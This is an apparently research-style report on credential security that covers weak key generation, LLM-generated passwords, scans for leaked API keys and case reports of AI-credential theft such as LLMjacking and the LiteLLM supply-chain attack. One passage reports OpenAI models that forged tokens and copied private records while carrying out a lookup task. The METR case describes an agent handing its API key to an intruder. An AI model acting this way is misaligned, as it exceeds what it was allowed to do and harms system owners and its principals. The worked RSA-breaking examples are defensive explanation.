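- Server B: 101 × 127 = 12,827

An attacker sees only the two products and looks for their greatest common divisor, using a method that goes back to Euclid. Divide the larger number by the smaller, then keep dividing the last divisor by the last remainder:

1. 12,827 = 1 × 11,413 + 1,414
2. 11,413 = 8 × 1,414 + 101
3. 1,414 = 14 × 101 + 0

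The last remainder before zero, 101, is the shared prime. Dividing it into the two products gives the other primes, 113 and 127.

The private keys are now easy to find. If both servers use 11 as their public exponent, server A's private exponent is 5,091, because 11 × 5,091 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (101 − 1) × (113 − 1) = 11,200. The same calculation for server B, with 100 × 126 = 12,600, gives 2,291. Both keys are broken, even though neither server leaked anything. With real keys of 2,048 bits, a computer finds the common divisor in a fraction of a second.

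Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues tried this on the whole internet in *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012). They collected public keys from millions of servers and checked them all together with a faster version of the calculation. This gave them the private RSA keys of 0.50 percent of the servers offering encrypted web connections (TLS) and 0.03 percent of those offering SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine.

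Most of these machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices without a keyboard or screen. Such a device often makes its key when someone first switches it on, before it has gathered any randomness. Thousands of identical devices may start from the same seed and find the same first prime. If the clock ticks or a network message arrives before a device looks for its second prime, that prime will differ from the others', as in the example. *Day 22*, a University of Minnesota lecture by McCamant, adds that virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out, are also at particular risk when they generate SSH keys early.

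A fault in smartcard chips, known as ROCA, involved no shortage of randomness at startup. Nemec, Sys and colleagues described it in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). The chipmaker Infineon had sped up its search for primes by building them from a formula:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. Only *k* and *a* varied from one prime to the next. In a 2,048-bit key, *M* was about 971 bits long and each prime was only 1,024 bits, so the primes had far fewer possible values than they should have. The pattern was also visible in the public key, so an attacker could tell which keys were worth attacking. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000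 identity cards.

ROCA belongs under key generation because RSA keys of the same length with properly random primes remained safe. It is still the hardest of these cases to classify, since the attack relied on advanced mathematics. The affected chips had passed security certification.

Bad random numbers can also expose a key that was secure when it was generated. Sony's PlayStation 3 ran only software signed with the company's private key, and the signing method needs a new random number for every signature. According to the University of Washington slides, Sony used the same number for all its system updates. Two signatures then give two equations with two unknowns, the repeated number and the private key. Hackers solved them in 2010 and could then make the console accept any software as genuine.

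### Keys that AI companies generate for their customers

Debian users and router owners generated keys on their own machines. An AI provider generates its customers' API keys centrally, which removes much of the risk. Its servers have usually been running long enough to collect plenty of randomness, and customers can't weaken the keys with a bad setting. An API key also has no mathematical structure for a greatest-common-divisor attack to exploit, and the provider can block repeated wrong guesses.

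The drawback is that one fault would affect every customer. If a provider's generator could produce only 32,768 different keys, an attacker making one guess a second could try them all in about nine hours and would find many customers' keys. No such case at an AI provider appears to be public.

Someone who steals an encrypted weight file can make unlimited guesses at its data key, so that key has to be properly random. A key-management service backed by secure hardware normally supplies it, but ROCA is a reason not to trust the quality of such hardware without evidence.

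Customers still create many secrets themselves, such as database passwords and the keys their servers use to sign login tokens. Some now ask a language model to generate these secrets.

### Passwords from language models

Language models are bad at generating passwords because they learn to produce likely text, and a good password is unpredictable. The most detailed test is *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026 by Irregular, the AI security company formerly called Pattern Labs. Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times in separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times.

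The password looks strong, and common strength meters rated a similar one as excellent. A truly random 16-character password drawn from 70 possible characters would have about 98 bits of randomness. Irregular measured how often each character appeared in each position and estimated about 27 bits, equivalent to about 134 million equally likely passwords. A computer can try that many in seconds if nothing slows the guessing. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used character probabilities from the model and estimated about 20 bits instead of the 120 expected from true randomness. That is equivalent to roughly a million possibilities.

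Even these figures overstate the passwords' strength. They are summed across positions as if each character were independent, but whole passwords recurred. An attacker who knew the most common password would have guessed 18 of Claude's 50 on the first try. CSO Online's *LLM-generated passwords are indefensible. Your codebase may already prove it* (2026) reports that a separate test by the security company Kaspersky also found that leading models produce predictable passwords.

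Coding agents, which write and run programs for their users, could avoid the problem with a one-line command that calls a proper generator. The newer agents in Irregular's test usually did so when asked to "generate" a password, but when asked to "suggest" one, Claude Code and Google's Gemini agent tended to make it up. Agents also put passwords they had made up into configuration files while setting up databases, and in one case wrote an API key into a program as its default value. The developer might never notice these guessable credentials.

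*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports that code written by models repeats familiar human mistakes, including hard-coded keys and weak randomness. Human programmers often misuse cryptography too. The paper cites an earlier study in which 88 percent of 11,748 Android applications misused at least one cryptographic function.

Passwords generated by AI models are rare so far, at least in public code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models and built a statistical profile of them. It then compared that profile with 34 million passwords published on GitHub, the code-sharing site, between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed 28,000 of them, or about one in 1,200, as model-generated and concluded that the problem was "not widespread". Its criteria were strict, so the true number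 may be higher.

All those 34 million passwords were already public, so an attacker could read them. Predictability matters for passwords in private systems, which GitGuardian's sample doesn't cover.

### Default and empty signing keys

A company that builds a service on an AI model usually has its own login system. After a user logs in, the server issues a token, which is a short signed message such as "this user is an administrator". In one common arrangement, the server signs every token with a single secret and accepts any token with a valid signature. Anyone who knows the secret can forge a token for any user without stealing that user's password.

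Some products ship with a default key. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) describes a default signing key in Kiali, a dashboard for managing cloud software. Attackers could forge tokens and gain administrator access to installations that still used the key. In October 2026 the vulnerability catalogue GCVE recorded another default key in a ready-made package of Express Gateway, a program that controls access to APIs. The record lists a demonstration attack but no known real attacks.

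Other products used weak values as keys. HAXcms, a program for running websites, used the character "0" as a signing key. According to CVELogic, that error and a second one let an outsider extract the system's private key and forge administrator tokens with one request. Apache StreamPark used the user's password as its secret key, so the key was no harder to guess than the password. GCVE recorded that flaw in December 2025.

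Two token libraries had a subtler fault in 2026. When an application looks up the signing key for an unknown user, it may get back an empty string. The signature calculation still works with an empty key, so anyone can produce a matching signature. GCVE recorded in July that a Ruby library accepted tokens forged this way, with no known attacks. CIRCL, which runs a similar catalogue, had listed a related flaw in LibJWT in May. Both cases count as software flaws, since the operators may have generated strong keys that the software then failed to use.

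A forged token isn't in itself evidence of bad key generation, because it can result from a guessable secret, a stolen one or a missing check. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI models asked to look up public data had broken into live systems, forging tokens and copying private records. The incident is evidence of bad key generation only if the secret turns out to have been weak.

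### How often generation is the cause

The MIT classification gives the best available ratio. Bad random numbers and weak keys caused 33 of the 269 flaws, or 12 percent. This is an upper limit for key generation, since programs also use random numbers for other purposes. Writing keys into programs, which is a storage mistake, caused 26. On those two figures, key generation caused slightly more flaws than writing keys into programs.

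But storage and distribution also include some of the 79 flaws in which applications sent, stored or logged readable data. If at least eight of those exposed passwords or keys, storage and distribution lead. That seems very likely, because Lazar and colleagues gave unencrypted web logins and readable stored passwords as typical examples. If all 79 did, the lead would be about three to one.

In Heninger and colleagues' scan, about 5 percent of the TLS servers found still used a default key from the manufacturer, ten times as many as had an RSA key the team could break through shared primes. A manufacturer may generate a default key properly but still make the mistake of giving every buyer a copy.

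These figures are counts of weaknesses, and documented thefts through badly generated keys are much rarer. Researchers found the shared primes and the ROCA fault, and Debian's own community found the fault in its keys. The PlayStation 3 is the clearest case here of outsiders using bad random numbers to obtain a company's key, though Sony's mistake was in how it used the key rather than how it generated it.

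## Scans for exposed API credentials

People often leave API keys in code that anyone can read, including public code on GitHub and the code that websites send to visitors. Companies and academics scan both for exposed credentials and regularly find thousands or millions. These scans are the best evidence of poor key handling, but they can't show whether it matters more than software flaws or dishonest staff, because they look only for credentials. The totals also depend heavily on what the scanner counts as a credential.

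### How a scanner recognises a secret

Many providers start their keys with a fixed label, such as AKIA for an Amazon AWS key ID or AIza for a Google API key. The scanner searches for the label followed by the right number and kind of characters, which for AWS means 16 capital letters or digits. Some matches are only placeholders. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git*, gave two strings that both fit the AWS format:

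- `AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX`
- `AKIAIMW6ASF43DFX57X9`

Only the second looks like a real key. To tell such strings apart automatically, the team rejected any that contained a common English word of five or more letters, or a run of four or more repeated or consecutive characters, such as AAAA or ABCD. It also rejected strings whose randomness was far from the average for that type of key. The measure of randomness was Shannon entropy:

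*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the fraction of the string that a given character makes up, and the sum runs over all the different characters. Seven of the 20 characters in the first string are X, so its entropy is only about 2.8 bits per character. The second string has about 3.8. (The word EXAMPLE would have ruled out the first string anyway.)

Passwords have no identifying label, so a scanner relies on randomness and context, such as the word "password" nearby. This produces more false alarms, because software contains many random-looking strings that don't grant access, such as session numbers and file fingerprints.

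The surest way for a scanner to check whether a key works is to send the provider a harmless request with it and see whether the provider accepts it. For AWS, the scanner uses a request that only returns the account's identifier. Meli and colleagues decided never to test keys, even harmlessly, because doing so could cost the owner money or reveal private data. The secrets they call "valid" are therefore strings that look right, and some may have stopped working.

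In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) scanned the home pages of about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and used live checks to test whether the keys worked. They found roughly 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 worked. Most of the false matches came from the pattern for GitHub keys, which accepted any string of 40 hexadecimal characters and produced 1.9 million candidates but only 119 working keys, or about one in 16,000. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, whose pattern was also too loose, about a fifth of the candidates worked.

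Of 1,037 candidate OpenAI keys, 181 worked. Most of the others had the right format, and the team concluded that their owners had already revoked or replaced them. A string that fails a live check may therefore never have been a key, or it may be a leaked key that has since been revoked or replaced.

Scanners can also miss a key that a program stores in encoded form or in pieces that it joins when it runs. One website operator told Demir's team that it had scrambled its key so that scanners wouldn't flag it.

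Other keys never appear in the source code that most scanners read. Before publishing a website, developers usually run a build tool that packs many files into one. If the tool is misconfigured, it replaces the name of a secret setting with the secret itself, and the website then sends the packed file to every visitor. Of the keys that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript files, 62 percent were in these packed files. The team recognised 557 types of credential but ran live checks for only 14 services, so its count of 1,748 working credentials is a minimum.

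### GitGuardian's count of public code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the largest count. The company sells secret detection, so it benefits when the problem looks large, but it publishes enough detail for readers to check most of its figures.

A scan of public GitHub commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project, found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, a reported 34 percent increase over 2024. Developers made 1.94 billion public commits that year, 43 percent more than the year before, so secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent. Active developers increased by 33 percent, so secrets per developer hardly changed. The growth came from more people publishing more code, and these totals show no sign that the average programmer became more careless.

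The 34 percent increase also depends on a recount of the 2024 total. GitGuardian originally reported 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, a figure that *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) repeats. Measured against that figure, 28.65 million is an increase of only 21 percent. The company has since applied a better filter for false positives to its older data, which must have lowered the 2024 total to about 21.4 million. Using the same filter for both years is fairer, but changing the filter can move the total by a tenth.

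Not all of the 28.65 million secrets GitGuardian counted are working keys. The company tests whether a secret works only for types of detection that tend to produce false alarms. It counts a string with a distinctive enough format without testing it.

Secrets for AI services numbered 1,275,105, or about 4.5 percent of the total. They rose by 81 percent, much faster than the number of commits, so AI keys became more common per commit. Better detection probably explains part of the rise. In 2025 GitGuardian added 105 detectors for specific providers, many of them AI services, and these can identify keys that it would previously have labeled "generic".

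The AI total of 1.28 million is also hard to confirm. GitGuardian says AI services accounted for 3.4 percent of the secrets it could link to a specific provider, or about 540,000. The rest presumably includes secrets that its software classed as AI-related from context.

GitHub blocks many well-known types of key before a developer can publish them, but it takes time to add a new provider, so keys for new AI companies are more likely to be exposed. GitGuardian cites the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in 2025 as an example of this delay.

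### Do coding agents leak more secrets?

GitGuardian reports that 3.2 percent of commits written with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. GitGuardian could study these commits separately because Claude Code usually adds a line to them.

The 1.5 percent appears to be the number of secrets per hundred commits, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits gives the same figure. If so, a commit containing ten keys counts ten times, and the share of commits that leaked anything is lower. The 3.2 percent doesn't quite fit GitGuardian's monthly figures, which peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1 percent) in August, because an average for the year can't exceed its highest month.

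Still, Claude Code's rate was more than twice the human rate in August. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as the human rate. People used Claude Code for 2.16 million public commits that month, up from 22 in January. For most of the year its commits were about twice as long as others, so it may have leaked no more secrets per line of code.

GitGuardian warns against blaming the gap on the tool alone, because a developer decides what to publish. The comparison also has no control group. Early adopters of coding agents may have worked on projects that needed more keys, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

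### Private code and chat messages

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal repositories and 5.6 percent of public ones, and concludes that internal repositories are six times more likely to contain a secret. A repository stores one project's code and its history. The conclusion is true per repository, but repositories vary greatly in size. One company repository may hold years of work by dozens of people, while many public ones hold a student's weekend project. The internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers, who may not be typical companies.

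Fewer people can read an internal repository than a public one, so a secret there is less exposed, but it is still useful to an intruder who is already inside. Many of the stolen credentials in Verizon's data were used at that stage. Searching code would miss some secrets, because 28 percent of the incidents GitGuardian recorded were entirely outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents.

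### When the user follows the instructions

The old claim is that the people who handle keys are to blame for leaks, and those who answered Demir's team often accepted the blame. Of 44 explanations, 31 described the exposure as an accident. Some owners said their keys were safe to publish because the keys could only read public data, but several of those owners were wrong about what the keys allowed. In other cases, however, users leaked keys by following their provider's instructions.

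The Model Context Protocol, introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Users list the tools in a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked. It doesn't say how many files it examined, so the share of users who made the mistake is unknown. Popular setup guides encouraged the mistake by telling people to write the key directly into the file. A user who then publishes the whole project publishes the key with it.

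Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, also hosts small applications that run them. It recommends storing keys on a separate settings page rather than in the code. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) analysed 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms and found thousands that leaked credentials. Their software flagged 936 applications whose developers had followed the official advice but whose keys may have leaked because the application wrote them to a publicly readable log. The researchers confirmed many of the cases they checked by hand.

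### Google changed what old keys could do

Meli and colleagues collected new GitHub files for nearly six months from October 2017 and also searched a snapshot of older projects. They found 201,642 different secrets, including 85,311 Google API keys, the most common type. They estimated from a manual review of AWS keys that about 94 percent of all the API secrets were sensitive. But Google was then telling developers that many of its keys were safe to publish, so AWS keys were a poor guide to Google keys and the estimate was probably too high.

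Google told developers to paste their API keys into their web pages, and wrote in a security checklist for its Firebase service that API keys were not secrets. This advice made sense at the time, because a website with a Google map needs a key to identify which customer Google should bill, and the visitor's browser has to send it.

Then Google added Gemini to the services that accept these keys. The consequences are the subject of Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes the scanner that Demir's team used. The problem develops in this order:

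1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and puts it on a public web page. By default, the key works for every service that the project has switched on.
2. Perhaps years later, a colleague switches on the Gemini API in the same project, for instance to try out an idea.
3. The map key now opens Gemini as well. Google sends no warning.
4. Anyone who copies the key from the web page can read files that the project's owner has uploaded to Gemini, or run the model at the owner's expense.

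Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on the public page of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After seeing examples from its own websites, it classified the problem as a bug on 2 December, and by 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from using Gemini. In early February 2026 it was still working on the underlying cause. Google has since said that new keys from its AI Studio will work only for Gemini by default, and that it will block leaked keys and notify their owners.

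This was an access-control failure by Google, which gave an existing credential more power without telling its owner. Customers could have prevented the problem by restricting each key to one service, and Google's website warned about unrestricted keys. But the person who switched on Gemini may not have known the map key existed, and the software developer Willison (2026) noted how easily this could happen by accident. Google's own staff missed it too, so it is hard to call the customers careless.

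Leon showed that an outsider could have used the keys but doesn't report that anyone did. The case also shows a weakness of scanning, because a scanner that correctly ignored Google Maps keys in 2022 would miss a serious exposure if it still ignored them today.

### Leaked keys keep working for years

GitGuardian retested old secrets in January 2026 and found that more than 64 percent of those it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked. One heading in its report overstates this as 64 percent of secrets leaked in 2022, but the figure excludes the many leaked secrets that no longer worked when scanned and others that couldn't be tested. The figure was nearly 70 percent a year earlier, so only about one in twelve of the secrets still working then stopped working during 2025.

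Meli and colleagues could measure only whether a secret was still visible. About 6 percent disappeared from the current version of the code within an hour of discovery and 12 percent within a day, but 81 percent were still there after 16 days. Most owners who removed a secret did so within a day, and those who left one up apparently never noticed or didn't care.

Demir and colleagues found that working keys on websites had been visible for an average of 12 months. They then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of keys exposed on the pages fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only 26 percent, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone with an old copy of the page could still use the key.

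After about six months, 660 keys still worked and the number visible on the pages had risen back to 1,019, probably because owners had accidentally republished them. Some owners may have thought deleting a key from the page was enough, while others may have used the same key elsewhere and been unable to revoke it without breaking something.

Revocation can be much quicker when the issuer handles it. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and found that about 2,600 belonged to website certificates that were still valid in September 2025. They emailed 600 organisations, and fewer than 10 percent replied. When they contacted the companies that had issued the certificates, those companies revoked all of them.

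Employees of AI developers also expose credentials. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in May that an xAI employee had left a key on GitHub that anyone could have used for two months to query the company's private models.

### How soon someone tries a leaked key

Researchers can measure scanning for exposed credentials by leaking a decoy. The decoy is usually a real AWS key that has no useful permissions and alerts its owner when someone tries it. By 2024 there were so many of these experiments that ramimac (2024) called running them "its own genre" in *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*.

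In an older test, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, an attacker had listed the account's servers, users and permissions within four minutes of the leak. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a wider comparison by the security firm Cybenari, which found that how quickly attackers acted on leaked keys varied greatly with where the keys were left. But according to prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets*, that study used only one key per place, so each time is a single observation. Pack (2024), in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys*, gave the same warning about his two decoys, one on GitHub and one in the code of an online shop.

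More recent experiments are larger. Codatus (*Who's watching private repos turn public*, 2026) ran a test with 75 keys in GitHub repositories that it switched from private to public. CyberDesserts (*Compromised in 90 seconds*, 2026) and hrbrmstr (*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, 2026) put decoys on fake servers and waited for thieves to take them.

| Place | Start of the clock | Time to first use | Experiment |
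|---|---|---|---|
| npm, a store of JavaScript packages | Key becomes public | Under 60 seconds | Cybenari |
| GitHub | Key becomes public | 127 seconds | Cybenari |
| GitHub, formerly private code | Code becomes public | 6 minutes | Codatus |
| Web server | Key becomes public | 47 hours | Cybenari |
| Code of an online shop | Key becomes public | 3 days | Pack |
| Docker Hub, a store of packaged software | Key becomes public | 6.9 days | Cybenari |
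| Fake AI servers | Thief takes the key | Under 90 seconds in most cases | CyberDesserts |
| Credential file on a fake server | Thief takes the key | 10 seconds | hrbrmstr |

The shortest time, 10 seconds, is the time between someone taking the key and trying it. The key may have been on the server for days before it was taken. In the tests, keys on public GitHub lasted a few minutes at most, which is too short for a developer to notice the mistake and fix it. A key on an ordinary website may last for days, but two observations are too few to establish that.

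Most people who try a leaked key do little with it. Outsiders used Codatus's keys 139 times, and 126 of those uses came from one operation that only checked whether the keys worked. Another eight came from a machine running Truffle Security's scanner. The other five came from a single machine that then listed the account's servers and databases. In Pack's test, almost all the attempts on the GitHub key came from one company. Someone who gets an alert from a decoy can't tell from the alert whether a thief was checking stolen keys or a researcher was running a scan like Demir's.

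Codatus, which was about to launch a product that warns of such mistakes, found that GitHub automatically reported the keys and AWS restricted them after 4.5 to 9 hours. By then, outsiders had been checking the keys for hours. Thirty-eight of the 139 uses came after Codatus had made the code private again.

The clearest evidence that thieves want AI services comes from hrbrmstr. On 29 August 2026, one of the fake machines gave 17 sets of decoy AWS credentials to a visitor in Tokyo, who tried them within ten seconds on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The visitor asked for the cheapest model, perhaps to check the credentials before selling them. The visitor's script also looked for files where programming tools store OpenAI and Anthropic keys. But the decoys were all AWS credentials, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a thief would use a stolen OpenAI key. It also doesn't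 show how much damage a thief would do, because the decoys had no permissions and Amazon refused every request to Bedrock.

No study here follows a large set of working keys from exposure to theft and loss. If thieves heavily used every working key they found on GitHub, many owners would notice the bill and revoke the key, so it would be surprising for most of the keys that worked in 2022 to still work in 2026. Perhaps many of those keys give access to nothing worth taking, or thieves use them too lightly for anyone to notice.

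The value of leaked keys varies a lot. GitGuardian estimates that about 10 percent of working secrets are harmless by nature, such as keys to test systems. Demir and colleagues checked what their 119 working GitHub keys could reach. Together they opened 9,720 repositories, but one opened 3,496 and some opened none.

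## Case reports of stolen API credentials and signing keys

Researchers who scan for exposed keys can count them, but they rarely learn what a thief does with one. Case reports fill part of that gap, because a victim or investigator describes what happened and in what order. The order of events lets us separate thefts that began with a badly handled key from those in which an earlier failure exposed the key.

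### METR's stolen key

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, described how it lost an API key in March 2026. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key to METR's account for public models, which any customer can use. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the internet, behind a Google login.

The researcher had relied on AI to write the web application, and the code contained a mistake in the login check. The check "failed open", so when it stopped working, it let everyone in. The application gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the internet for several days.

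METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent supplied it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to keep access to it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000.

METR took so long to notice partly because heavy use was normal. Its staff often run large tests, and they had learned to ignore the many odd error messages these produce. The internal usage dashboard also didn't show everyone when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding the rate limit. The AI developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. METR lost no money, and the $600,000 is what the credits would have cost a paying customer.

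Under the five-part scheme, the entry point was a software flaw, the faulty login check. Poor key handling then exposed the key, because the researcher had put an employer's credential on a personal server where an agent could read it. The key also had no spending limit, which is an access-control failure, but METR couldn't have fixed it because there was no way to set a limit on keys of that kind at the time.

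METR had limited the damage in advance by keeping more sensitive credentials away from most staff. This researcher had no keys to unreleased models or to models without their normal safeguards. After the theft, METR revoked all the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. An outside security firm checked METR's finding that the thief had taken only the one key.

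A second incident two months later showed that such separation can fail. In early May 2026, attackers began a sustained campaign of probing METR's public systems and trying to deceive its staff, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of test results. The database should have held results only from public models, but someone had mistakenly put some sensitive model data in it. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

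### Theft of paid AI use

LLMjacking, named after large language models (LLMs), means running AI models at someone else's expense. The thief either uses the models or sells access to them. Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the word in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

FortiGuard Labs, part of the security company Fortinet, described a typical case in September 2026. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* that the attack began with a leaked administrator key to a company's AWS account. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, the attacker used the key to create a new user in the account, subscribed to one or more AI models on Amazon's online marketplace and began running them.

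Creating the new user gave the attacker a second way in. Even if the company had found and deleted the leaked key, the new user would still have existed and could have had its own credentials. The requests also looked normal because they came from a valid account with permission to make them.

The attacker probably got in through bad key handling, but Red Sky Alliance's account doesn't explain how the key leaked. Two other mistakes increased the damage: the key never expired, and it gave control of the whole account. The article gives no loss for this case. Its figures of $46,000 to more than $100,000 a day come from earlier research on what a victim could lose.

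A key with limited permissions can be nearly as dangerous as one with broad permissions if it allows an attacker to gain more. Sysdig investigated an attack that started with AWS credentials in public storage buckets. According to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, the credentials belonged to a user with few permissions, but that user could change the code of a small program already in the account. The attacker, apparently with help from a language model, rewrote the program so that it created administrator keys.

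This took less than ten minutes. The attacker then moved through 19 different identities in the account, ran AI models through Bedrock and started up expensive graphics chips. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that the customer had misconfigured its storage. The first failure was clearly in key handling, because someone had stored working credentials in a public folder. Making the folder public was also an access-control failure. Either keeping the credentials out of the folder or keeping the folder private would have stopped this route.

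#### An $82,000 bill in two days

Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that someone used a small Mexican software company's Google Cloud key to run two Gemini models, one for text and one for images, between 11 and 12 February 2026. The bill came to $82,314.44. The company normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services.

The developers noticed the surge, deleted their exposed keys and switched Gemini off. They also turned on two-factor authentication, which would help if the thief had got the key by logging in to their account, but wouldn't stop someone who had copied it without logging in.

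They asked Google to reduce the bill. A Google representative said that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, and by 5 March the company had received no reduction. One of the developers argued that such a jump was obviously abuse and that cloud providers should protect customers against it. Google could see the usage as it happened, regardless of who was to blame for losing the key.

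Nobody has established how the thief got the key. Some people online suggested that the developers had published it with their code, but the developers denied knowingly exposing it. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) covered the change that gave old Google keys access to Gemini and mentioned the bill, but had no evidence that the change was the cause. Both articles also depend on the developers' account. The entry point is therefore recorded here as unknown rather than as bad key handling.

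#### How thieves sell stolen access

Losses at larger companies can be much higher. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes findings by Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant, which had worked on several LLMjacking cases that year. Some involved charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

The researchers found that some criminals break into companies while others run services that pool and resell the stolen access. One such service, Jet Night, sold unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models for about $60 a month. Comparable legal subscriptions cost $100 to $250, and Google's researchers believe the service can profit only by using stolen keys.

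A supplier to the subscription service Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving one company with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in that much. The service had several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. Revocation works well once someone notices the theft, but the thieves can switch to another company's key.

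Defenders may have very little time to notice an attack. Business Standard (2026) reports a May 2026 case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, so a daily usage report would have come far too late. Alerts can also miss an attacker's first use of stolen keys. One group in Google's report tested keys with requests too small to trigger an alert.

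In Mandiant's cases, attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, a category that covers several different failures. A group Google calls UNC6993 used a badly configured key in one attack. It also relied on human error, running a fake sign-up page that tricked visitors into pasting in data containing a working access token. Another attacker exploited a software flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models.

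Thieves have begun to automate the search for such programs. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon uncovered in November 2026. The attackers' AI agents looked for exposed AI applications, stole their API keys, tested them and used them to pay for more searching. METR's server would have been a suitable target. Amazon learned of the campaign because the agents sent requests, including records of their work, to decoy servers. The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the agents hadn't necessarily broken into all of them.

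### How one poisoned package exposed many companies' keys

LiteLLM was also involved in a much larger theft in March 2026, when attackers published fake versions of it that stole credentials. Programmers use LiteLLM to reach models from many providers through one interface, so a machine that runs it often holds several companies' API keys.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explained how they thought this had happened. They are the chief executive and chief technology officer of LiteLLM, and their account gives this sequence:

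1. Attackers tampered with Trivy, a tool that checks software for security problems.
2. LiteLLM's automatic build system, which tests and publishes new versions, ran the tampered copy. The developers hadn't "pinned" Trivy, meaning they hadn't told the system to use only a particular version they had checked.
3. The build system ran all its steps in one shared environment. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were there too, as settings that any step could read, and the false scanner took them.
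4. On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two false versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages.
5. Companies whose systems automatically installed the latest version ran the attackers' code.

The attackers directly uploaded finished LiteLLM packages containing malicious code. That code was never in LiteLLM's public source, so a customer who read the source would have found nothing wrong.

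According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the false packages searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and the settings where programs commonly keep API keys. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. In *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, Coopersmith (2026) warned a security mailing list that one version ran its stealing code whenever Python started, even if the program being started didn't use LiteLLM.

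Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital, which provides technology for England's health service, gives the period as 10:39 to 13:38, almost three hours. LiteLLM also told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 that they might be affected.

The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. These figures are best treated as rough because they come from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents. They count the organisations that the attack reached and don't measure how many of their credentials anyone later used. No reliable figure for the total loss appears to exist.

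LiteLLM's own loss began with an access-control failure. Its executives said the scanner "had access to secrets it should not have had". Poor key handling made the failure much more serious, because the publishing credentials were long-lived and worked for anyone who copied them. The company has since begun replacing them with temporary ones.

Poor key handling explains less of what happened to LiteLLM's users. A company could have generated its keys properly, stored them in the usual place and replaced them every 90 days, and still have lost them all that afternoon. Its mistake was to run newly published outside code, unchecked, where that code could read the keys. Users of LiteLLM's official ready-made package were not affected, because that package specified fixed versions of its components.

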